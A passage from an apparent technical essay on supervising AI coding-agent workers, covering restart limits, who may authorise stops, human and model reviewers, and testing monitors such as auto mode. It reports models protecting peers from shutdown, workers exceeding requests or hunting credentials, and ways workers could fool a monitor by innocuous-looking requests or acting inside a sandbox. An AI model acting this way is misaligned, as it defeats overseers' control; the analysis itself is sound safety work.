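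Restart limits at different levels multiply. If a top-level supervisor allows ten restarts and the one below it also allows ten, a broken process can restart 100 times before the program stops. Agent systems often have more than two levels. If a worker tries each command three times, its supervisor tries three workers, and the agent that delegates the task does so three times, the same command could run 27 times. Keeping a single count of attempts for the task across all levels would prevent this.

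Terminating every process under the supervisor, as Erlang does, suits processes that depend on one another but would be wasteful for coding agents with separate tasks. Their supervisor should set aside only the failing task and report it to whoever assigned it, along with what each worker tried and where it failed. The recipient can then, for example, rewrite the task, grant a missing permission or drop the step that can't succeed.

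### A penalty that fades with time

The drawback of a fixed period is that a stop counts in full until the period ends, then not at all. Internet routers have long used a penalty that fades instead. Routers send neighbouring routers updates about which addresses they can reach, so a connection that keeps failing and recovering spreads repeated updates across the network. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (1998), by Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, set out a standard way to ignore such a route until it is stable.

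Each change adds points to the route's penalty, and the penalty halves after a fixed time, the half-life h. If nothing more happens, a penalty that starts at P falls after t minutes to

P × 2^(−t/h).

The router ignores a route once its penalty exceeds a suppression threshold, and uses it again once the penalty falls to a lower reuse threshold, R. If the penalty is P and its half-life is h, the wait is h × log₂(P/R).

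A supervisor could apply the same rule to workers, with 1,000 points for each stop, a half-life of 15 minutes and a reuse level of 750. A worker with 3,000 points would have 1,500 after 15 minutes and 750 after 30, when the supervisor could restart it.

The result depends heavily on how often the supervisor stops the worker. With a suppression threshold of 2,000, a worker stopped every 12 minutes crosses it at the fourth stop, with about 2,090 points. If the stops come every 20 minutes, the penalty decays too much between them to rise above about 1,660. The half-life therefore has to suit the time workers take to fail. For a task that runs for hours, the half-life should probably be several hours as well.

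### How damping hid healthy routes

Damping was meant to spare routes that were usually stable. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that it could instead hide a route for up to an hour after the route had recovered from a single failure.

A single failure could be penalized several times. In the simplest example, five routers are all connected to one another, and one of them loses its route to a destination. The other four still have indirect routes through each other stored, so they try these one after another, announcing each new choice before it fails too. A router outside the group receives three announcements and a withdrawal. At 500 points for each announcement and 1,000 for the withdrawal, the penalty it assigns to the route reaches almost 2,500. That is above the default threshold of 2,000 on Cisco's routers, so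 when the original route comes back, the outside router ignores it for at least 15 minutes.

In simulations of larger groups, damping increased the wait from less than 30 seconds to as much as an hour. The simulated networks were simple, but Mao and colleagues also reproduced the effect on real routers and found frequent examples of such changes in records of internet traffic. Pei, Massey and Zhang later found that damping worked as intended only for routes that flapped persistently.

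Many operators turned damping off. In *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (2014), Pelsser, Bush and colleagues recommended turning it back on with a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They relied on a week of measurements at one router in 2010.

| Suppression threshold | Routes suppressed | Updates remaining, compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13% | 53% |
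| 6,000 | 1.3% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 89% |

When the threshold was raised from 2,000 to 6,000, nine in ten of the routes that had been suppressed no longer were, and about a fifth of the updates were still removed. This was possible because 3% of the routes accounted for 36% of the messages.

Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers not to change their defaults, since that could disrupt existing networks. Extreme Networks' *BGP4 Route Flap Dampening*, a manual for one company's devices, still lists a default of 2,000. An engineer who copies a default may therefore be using a setting that experts rejected years ago.

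Copying the threshold of 6,000 for AI workers would also be a mistake. At 1,000 points a stop and a 15-minute half-life, a worker would exceed it only if the supervisor stopped it more often than about every four minutes. It would be more useful to count causes instead of signals. If one network fault makes a worker miss three heartbeats and fail two commands, the supervisor should add one penalty, or none if the fault affects every worker. Pelsser and colleagues also note that an attacker can fake flapping to get someone else's route suppressed. Similarly, someone who can repeatedly trigger false flags against a worker could keep it out of service, so a person should be able to clear the penalty.

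### Two faults in a restart limit for agents

In April 2026, a contributor called rileywhite proposed automatic restarts for Gas City, which is a system for running coding agents and comes from the same organisation as Gas Town. The controller would monitor each worker's screen output, and kill and restart any worker whose output hadn't changed for longer than a set timeout. A circuit breaker would quarantine any worker killed three times within twice the timeout.

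In the first version, the breaker could never trip because the controller erased its count of kills after each one. The count was part of the controller's record of the worker, which it cleared so that it could start monitoring afresh. Reviewers found the fault, and rileywhite added a separate reset that kept the count.

The new reset also had a fault. It set the worker's first-seen time to zero, so the worker's grace period appeared to have ended long ago. The controller could then kill a restarted worker after one timeout, instead of the intended timeout plus grace period. The first round of reviews approved this fix, but a later review caught the mistake. The controller now starts the grace period from the restart.

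There may be a third fault. With the grace period working, each kill comes at least one timeout and one grace period after the last, so the first and third kills are more than two timeouts apart. The first is then too old to count, so if the code matches its description, the breaker still can't trip for a worker that keeps getting stuck. The tests might not reveal this, because at least one appears to place earlier kills inside the counting period by hand. A period of three timeouts plus three grace periods would leave some room.

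Two of the AI workers that wrote the proposal's code stopped running before they had committed their changes. Another agent found the changes in their folders and saved them, so the replacement workers did not have to start over.

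## Deciding who may give the order

When a supervisor has used up its permitted restarts, somebody else has to decide what happens to the worker. For every other action a supervisor can take, an organisation must also choose whether to let it act alone or require approval from a person or another model. Waiting for approval prevents some false stops, but harm can continue in the meantime, and the approver can also be wrong.

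### Four levels of authority

| Arrangement | Delay before the stop | Errors it removes | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor acts alone | Seconds | None | None, but mistakes can go unnoticed |
| The supervisor acts, then reports to a person | Seconds | False stops end once someone reads the report | The person may reverse a correct stop |
| A second supervisor must agree | Seconds to a minute | False stops that the second supervisor recognises | Missed misbehaviour when it wrongly objects or has hung |
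| A person must agree | Minutes to hours | False stops that come from not knowing what the user wanted | Missed misbehaviour when the person is inattentive or away |

Reporting a stop afterwards is enough if a person can still reverse it. If the worker has already lost six hours of unsaved work, the report can only help prevent the next mistake.

A supervisor can also report without acting. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works this way, and the company's safety and security staff review its moderate alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

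Who should be allowed to give the order depends on how fast the harm happens and whether anyone can reverse it. A deletion is fast and may be irreversible, so the supervisor should hold the command without asking anyone, then get a second opinion. An intrusion that takes hundreds of actions is slower but just as hard to reverse, so the supervisor can pause the worker and ask a person. When a worker is wasting $20 an hour in a loop, a person's attention may cost more than the harm, so the supervisor can restart the worker from saved progress and report it later.

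Pausing first and asking afterwards makes a slow reply less dangerous, but a healthy worker loses time while it waits. In the earlier example, half an hour's delay at $20 an hour meant that a mistaken pause cost $10. People can take far longer than that to respond. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

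At $20 an hour, those waits would cost $78 and $270. If a mistaken pause costs $270, the supervisor should be at least 13% sure, rather than 0.55%, before it pauses the worker. People presumably answer an urgent alert sooner than a routine review, so an organisation should measure its own response times before it sets the threshold.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

Requiring a person's agreement is useful only if that person notices what is wrong. In Anthropic's study, paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why, refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers refused.

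| Whose objection blocks the command | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| The tester's | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier's | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one's | 943 (89.6%) |
| Only both together | 137 (13.0%) |

Letting either a person or the classifier refuse commands would have stopped six more. Requiring the person to confirm each of the classifier's blocks would have let through 800 more. The last row is probably too pessimistic for a real supervisor, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt with no warning, while a real supervisor could explain to the person why it flagged the command.

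The study's other limits could explain part of the gap, since the vendor ran it and the testers were not working in their own code. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 19 in 20 after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

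The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves would put some of the riskiest work in the manual group.

Outside the company, Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% over the period they studied, while approval of code written by people in the same projects fell. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and the drop was concentrated among those who had become more approving. Reviewers whose approval rate barely changed commented about as much as before. This suggests that at least some of the rise came from less careful reading, though the agents' code may also have improved.

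Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they also clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped a review when they were short of time.

### Asking people fewer and better questions

People seem to think harder about larger questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Plans come up less often than commands and cover the whole approach, so each one gives the user more to judge. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different method, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

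Experienced users may make a similar shift, from checking each command to watching the direction of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often.

Asking users less often would not be enough, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed most of the dangerous commands. The prompt also has to show what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent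 Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes give users the most information, but that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command.

When a person approves requests to stop workers, a habit of clicking "yes" causes false stops rather than missed misbehaviour. Suppose a supervisor asks to terminate 100 workers, of which 17 are misbehaving. A person who approves 97% of requests without reading them would prevent only two or three of the 83 false stops.

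A request to terminate a worker agent should state what the agent was about to do, what the user originally asked for, and what work would be lost if it were stopped. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether someone could recover from the action. Its participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A person can spot this only by comparing the action with the original request.

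The rule should also specify what happens if nobody replies. A worker suspected of misconduct should stay paused, but the supervisor can restart a stuck worker from its saved progress.

Automatic review helps to keep these questions rare, as it did with Codex.

### What a second supervisor adds

A second model can reply in seconds at any hour, but its agreement is informative only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together). When one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors had been independent.

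The table applies that correlation to the error rates of auto mode's classifier, which misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. It assumes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a second supervisor with the same error rates.

| Rule | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor decides | 83 | 400 | 17% |
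| Two must agree, with independent errors | 69 | 2 | 98% |
| Two must agree, with a correlation of 0.56 | 77 | 224 | 25% |

The second supervisor would remove nearly all the false blocks if the two supervisors' errors were independent, but with correlated errors it removes fewer than half and lets six more harmful actions through. The real correlation could be higher or lower, because choosing between two answers is a different task from judging an agent's actions.

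Adding more models to a panel doesn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if their votes had been independent. A supervisor should therefore not treat a unanimous verdict as near-certain.

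Weaker models' errors are more independent of those leading models make, but they are also more frequent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. The small models chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so one with a veto would block roughly a third of the correct stops. Checking a fact, such as who owns the job a worker wants to cancel, will often be more useful than asking another model's opinion.

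### Whether supervisor and worker should be different models

Using a separate conversation seems to matter more than using a different model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same actions both in a new conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code influenced by planted instructions in the original conversation as in a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

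In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A supervisor can therefore use the same model as the worker, as long as it judges actions outside the worker's conversation. Codex Auto-review meets this condition by running as a separate agent. Trębacz and colleagues add that this separation makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

Using a different model for the supervisor still has some advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, especially from models from the same provider or family. But changing provider may not help much, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. An organisation should probably choose whichever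 model makes the fewest mistakes on the organisation's own cases, because the stronger reviewers that OpenAI tried were better at recognising both danger and what the user wanted.

The supervisor may also protect the worker. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes disobey their users to prevent another model's shutdown, even though nobody asked them to protect it. An ordinary program should therefore carry out each stop and confirm that the worker has ended. That program can't correct a supervisor that reports a misbehaving worker as healthy, so people should also check a sample of the workers the supervisor clears.

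### When the supervisor is the danger

A tool that can disable every machine in a company is useful to an attacker. On 11 March 2026, attackers struck Stryker, a medical technology company. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they appear to have erased devices around the world at the same time using the remote wipe function of Microsoft Intune, a program for managing an organisation's computers and phones. Administrators normally use that function to protect data on a lost device.

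A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged other organisations to tighten their controls, as AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) reports. Its recommendations, listed by Manufacturing Business Technology, include requiring a second administrator's account to approve high-impact actions such as wiping a device. An order to terminate many workers should need a second approval too. The second approver must have separate credentials, because an attacker who controls both accounts can approve the order twice.

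A supervisor can also do damage without an attacker, as Gas Town's Deacon did when it killed healthy workers. If a supervisor hangs, commands that need its approval wait indefinitely unless something else watches it, as in Gas Town's chain of watchers. Workers or planted text can also deceive a supervisor. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not approved. They warn that a worker hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not see its actions.

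The supervisor's credentials should let it pause workers and, within its limits, terminate them, but should not let it use the workers' access to customer data or change its own rules. Workers must not be able to reach these credentials. One worker went looking for other credentials after an authentication error, and a worker that does this might find the supervisor's if they are within reach.

A separate program should record every stop in a log that the supervisor cannot alter. Each entry should include the evidence, the estimated probability of misbehaviour, the action, who agreed to it, and whether anyone later reversed it. An organisation can use the log to check the supervisor's probabilities against what turned out to be true, and to notice if the supervisor stops one team's workers unusually often.

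Users and workers should have a right to appeal to a person through a channel the supervisor doesn't control. An appeal should not lift the stop automatically, because a misbehaving worker could then continue just by appealing. The person should look at the log before reading the worker's explanation, which may be persuasive but false. The organisation also has to keep the state of a terminated session until the appeal is over. If half of all replies take more than 13.5 hours, a day could be too short, and a week would be safer.

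Appeals take up people's attention, and an appeal for every false block would bring back the constant interruptions that led organisations to use a supervisor. It makes sense to reserve appeals for pauses, terminations and withdrawn permissions, and to let the worker deal with a single blocked command by trying a safer one.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

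Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each stop, so a supervising agent may stop workers by itself as long as people can also intervene. The article's reference to a safe state suggests that a control that kills a worker halfway through a database migration might not meet the requirement.

Under the same article, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

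The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisations have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, as the AI Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This is a low threshold for stopping, but it applies to the use of a whole system, not to a single worker agent's session.

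Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that fixes bugs in a shopping website probably would not.

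Some industries may have other rules. American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings* reports that the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, expects more than one privileged user to approve certain administrative changes. A bank should not assume that a second AI supervisor would count as one of those users.

### Should stopping need less authority than restarting?

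Many people would let almost anyone stop a worker but require more authority to start it again. A mistaken pause usually causes some delay, while resuming a dangerous worker could let it finish the harm. One alarming command may be enough reason to pause a worker, but to resume it safely, someone needs to know why it proposed the command and whether the cause is gone. In 2012, GitHub's engineers caused little trouble by turning off the automation for their main database, but much more by turning it back on.

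The argument against making it easy to stop workers is that stopped workers accumulate if restarting them is hard. Suppose every false flag pauses a worker, only a person can resume it, and nobody is awake for ten hours. If the supervisor reviews 25 actions per worker each hour and wrongly flags 0.4% of them, about 63% of healthy workers would be paused by morning. Users might reasonably respond by turning the supervisor off. An attacker who gained only the power to stop workers could also shut down the whole operation.

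Some stops, such as wiping a device or terminating a worker with unsaved work, are also harder to undo than any restart. Moving a database from one server to another can be just as disruptive, which is why GitHub reserved that decision for people after its 2012 outages.

The argument for easy stops is strong when someone can quickly reverse the stop, so pausing a worker should need less authority than resuming it, and terminating one with unsaved work should need more than either. Who may resume a worker also depends on why it was paused. A supervisor that paused workers because their model provider was down can resume them by itself once the provider recovers, but if it suspected misconduct, someone who knows what the user wanted should decide whether to resume them.

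| Action | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an irreversible command | The supervisor alone | The user |
| Pause a worker on suspicion of misconduct | The supervisor, which then reports | The user or the person on duty |
| Cut off a harmful transfer already under way | The supervisor, which reports at once | The person on duty |
| Restart a stuck worker from saved progress | The supervisor, which then reports | Seldom necessary |
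| Terminate a worker with unsaved work | The person on duty | Nobody can fully reverse it |
| Stop every worker | A person, with a separate control | A person, a few workers at a time |

A second supervisor is most useful when a pause is doing damage and no human is available. For example, a worker paused at 3 a.m. may hold a lock that keeps customers from placing orders. If the supervisor can't safely release the lock while the worker is paused, a second supervisor could agree to terminate the worker before morning, even though some of its work would be lost.

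## Testing the rule before and after granting the power

An organisation can decide who may stop a worker and on what evidence, but it won't know how well the rule works until the supervisor has watched real workers. It can learn most of this before the supervisor has any power, in roughly this order:

1. Let the supervisor record what it would have stopped, without acting.
2. Have people judge a sample of its decisions, including cases it let pass.
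3. Replay past incidents.
4. Plant faults with a known right answer.
5. Grant the mildest action first, and add harsher ones as the results justify them.

### Recording stops without making them

During the trial, the supervisor gets the same evidence it would in service and logs its decisions. Existing safeguards stay on because the supervisor isn't protecting anyone yet.

OpenAI tried something similar before it used Auto-review internally. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%, so this result shows only that Auto-review would rarely interrupt people. To test whether it would block dangerous actions, they used separate synthetic cases, and it denied 90.3% of the overeager actions.

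The workers in the log carry on after the point where the supervisor would have stopped them, so some of its later flags should not count. If it would have terminated a worker at 10:00, only that flag should count, because it would never have flagged the same worker at 10:05 and 10:20. The log also can't show whether a blocked worker would have found a safer way to continue or looked for a way around the block.

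The trial has to last long enough to produce a useful number of stops. Auto-review denied seven of every 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. At that rate, collecting 100 denials would take about 143,000 actions.

### Judging a sample of decisions

The judges should see the full record, including what happened afterwards, but not the supervisor's verdict, which might sway them. Two people should judge some of the cases separately to measure how often they disagree.

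Checking only the stops can't reveal harmful actions that the supervisor let through, and checking passed actions at random reveals few of them. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, auto mode's classifier would let through about 17 harmful actions among 99,500 harmless ones. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have about an 84% chance of finding no harmful actions.

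The judges would do better to look where misses are most likely. About ten of the 17 misses would be among the 8,100 actions that the fast filter flagged and the slower review released, or about one in 800. Only about one in 14,000 of the other passed actions would be harmful. The judges could therefore read a large share of the released actions and a smaller share of the rest, then scale up each result separately. If they found three misses in 2,000 released actions, they would estimate about 12 in all 8,100.

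### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stops that were right | Right stops divided by all stops | It depends on the base rate, so a test full of harmful cases inflates it |
| Share of misbehaviour caught | Harmful cases stopped divided by all harmful cases | Harm that nobody noticed is missing from the total |
| Time from first harmful act to stop | The median and the longest | It leaves out harm that nothing stopped |
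| Work lost per false stop | Total loss from false stops divided by their number | An average can hide one very large loss |
| Share of stops later reversed | Reversed stops divided by all stops | Users may not bother to reverse a false stop, or may reverse a right one |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when misbehaviour is rare. In the same example, auto mode's classifier would be right about 99.6% of the time, while a supervisor that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

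A supervisor can catch most misbehaviour and still be slow. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent did something harmful one hour into a ten-hour session, the alert could come nine and a half hours later.

The organisation also has to define the first harmful act. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models and monitors, asks whether a monitor should step in when a worker introduces a risky change or when it runs or publishes that change. Measuring the supervisor's delay from when the change is introduced gives longer delays, but it also shows how much warning the supervisor had.

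### Netflix's detector for faulty servers

Netflix published two of these measures for an automatic system that removed servers. The company's *Tracking down the Villains* (2015) describes servers that passed their health checks but were slow or returned too many errors. The detector compared servers doing the same job, grouped those with similar readings, and flagged any server with few close neighbours. The owner of each service chose which reading to watch, how long a server had to deviate, and how the system should respond, from sending an email to terminating the server.

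Engineers checked a week of data on 1,960 servers by hand. Of the servers the detector had flagged, 93% were faulty, and it had found 87% of all the faulty ones. Netflix doesn't give the number of faulty servers but says under 1% are typically faulty. If that was true here, the only whole numbers that fit are 15 faulty servers, 13 of them found, and one false flag. The detector's true detection rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

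Netflix could tolerate mistakes because a new server immediately replaced any server the system terminated. Sanden (2015), in *Automating Operational Decisions in Real-time*, counts 225 automatic interventions in one week. If 7% of those were wrong, about 16 healthy servers were affected, and almost nothing was lost. Mistakenly terminating 16 AI workers, each with $300 of unsaved work, would waste $4,800.

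### How little a small sample proves

The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier comes from nine misses in 52 cases. A standard way to find the range of true rates that could reasonably have produced such a result is Wilson's formula. For a share p of n cases, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many, or 208. At the same miss rate, the interval would then run from about 13% to 23%.

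Finding the other 156 cases would be slow. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, workers would have to take about 156,000 more actions, and somebody would have to recognise every harmful one. A larger sample collected the same way would still omit dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic's cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it.

A perfect score on a small test can also be weak evidence. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions before they run. The system's default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but a system that wrongly blocked 5.8% of legitimate actions, about 15 times auto mode's rate, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. The strictest settings blocked 18 of the 50, so an organisation needs to test the settings it will use.

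Repeating the same test provides less evidence than running the same number of different tests. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and Anthropic reports that none succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But there were only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the runs of a scenario nearly always have the same result, that limit is closer to 4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

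### Replaying incidents and planting faults

Because real misbehaviour is rare, an organisation has to add test cases, and past incidents are a good place to start. The easiest method is to show the supervisor a recording of an incident step by step, as Anthropic did with the transcripts of its break-ins. Rebuilding the original situation and letting a worker act again takes more effort, but it also shows how the worker responds to being blocked. The Gas Town contributor who gave new jobs to 13 workers with reused names did this on a small scale.

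Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 types of task from documented incidents, known security flaws and the behaviour of common tools. A script restores the starting state before each run. Afterwards, a program compares the state with a list of things the worker should have changed and a list of things it had to leave alone, so nobody has to interpret a transcript to score the run. Ji and colleagues also worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague. They tested workers with no supervisor, but the same tasks could be used to measure how much harm a supervisor prevents.

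Past incidents include only what has already gone wrong, so the test also needs planted faults. Each planted fault should have a harmless counterpart, or a supervisor that blocks everything unfamiliar will score well. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid a deletion or an overwrite in tools that a worker was asked to run. They also made a "safe twin" of each task, with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

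Reviewers that read only the text of a command blocked both the dangerous tasks and their harmless twins. Wu and colleagues' system first runs the command in a sandbox and shows the reviewer its effects, then keeps or undoes the changes. It blocked one of the 102 twins (about 1%), but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 5%.

### Why the test set decides the score

Anthropic and outside researchers have measured how often auto mode misses harmful actions on several sets of cases.

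| Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 commands planted in the study of paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 142 harmful actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, but most of the variation probably comes from the cases. Other reviewers' scores vary as much. Wu and colleagues tested six existing systems and found that harm occurred in 14.8–21.2% of tasks on one benchmark and in 35.3–94.1% on the benchmark with hidden faults.

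The 81% miss rate comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test from April 2026. The researchers gave a worker 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The worker attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful ones and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 19.8%. The 95% interval for the miss rate, 74% to 87%, doesn't overlap with the interval for Anthropic's 52 cases.

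Both results can be true because they come from different kinds of work. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary sessions in which a worker went too far. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs with nearly identical names and different owners. Without tool results, the classifier often can't tell which target is permitted.

The stress test also counted 93 file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier, so all 51 harmful edits counted as misses. For example, when the usual command for cancelling jobs was missing, the worker could edit the file that listed them. On the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones, so the edits account for only a small part of the gap.

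A language model judged the actions, which could have distorted the result. But a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, and changing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The tasks were artificial, though, and auto mode has changed since. The 81% is more relevant to an organisation whose users often write "clean up the old jobs" on a shared cluster, and the 17% to one whose workers mostly edit code in their own folders.

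More than half of the actions in the stress test were harmful, and 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.1% of blocks would be correct. The share of correct blocks therefore has to be measured on real traffic, which is one reason to start with a trial in which the supervisor records its decisions without blocking anything.

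### Testing again after a fix

Once developers have seen a test case, they can fix that case without fixing the general weakness. Apollo Research avoided this problem in its two-week exercise with Anthropic by holding some cases back. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones auto mode missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the worker's environment, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

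The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are roughly consistent. If the old version missed 12 of 100 unseen attacks, the new one would catch six of those and miss about two of the other 88, for a total of about eight misses.

The result is good evidence that the improvement was general, and also that an update can do worse on cases that used to work. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, or whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions, which someone deciding whether to install it would need to know.

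### Granting the mildest action first

After the trial, the supervisor could begin by holding irreversible commands, then pause workers, and terminate them only if the results are good enough. Each step should have a target based on the thresholds calculated earlier. In the example with $300 of unsaved work, terminating was better than pausing only if the chance that it was right was above 59%, so the organisation should be confident that more than 59% of the proposed terminations are right.

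If judges find that 14 of 20 proposed terminations were right, the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, but the confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the supervisor should still be allowed only to pause workers. If 70 of 100 were right, the interval would run from 60% to 78%, and its lower end would just meet the target.

The organisation can also grant each power over only some of the workers. Sanden describes how Netflix released new software to six servers, kept six others on the old version for comparison, and continued only if at least about 95% of the measurements matched. A supervisor could similarly act on a random half of the workers and only record its decisions for the rest. The organisation could soon tell whether the supervisor was delaying ordinary work, but it would need much longer to detect a difference in serious harm, because serious harm is rare.

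Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages. It was optional at first and became the default on three plans in August 2026, while administrators of larger organisations had more time to review it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but scripted runs still began with manual approval.

### When to suspend the power

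A supervisor that passed its tests can become unreliable later, so the rule should specify in advance what suspends the supervisor's power to terminate workers. The suspension should last until a person has found the cause of the problem, and the supervisor should continue to hold dangerous commands and pause workers in the meantime.

One trigger is a burst of terminations. Suppose a supervisor normally proposes four terminations a day. If they are independent, 10 or more in a day will happen by chance about three times a year, and 12 or more about once in three years. A reasonable trigger would therefore be 12. The count should include terminations that the supervisor proposed but wasn't allowed to make, because a limit of two terminations an hour would otherwise hide most of a burst.

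A burst of interventions can have an innocent cause. Netflix had 225 interventions in one week, about twice the average for the previous 11 weeks, possibly because more teams had started using the detector.

A rise in the share of terminations that people reverse is more direct evidence that the supervisor is making mistakes. If people normally reverse 5%, three or more reversals in ten terminations would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But reversals come late if people take hours to respond, and a low share may only mean nobody is checking. Judges should therefore keep reviewing a small sample of stops and of cases the supervisor let pass for as long as it is in use.

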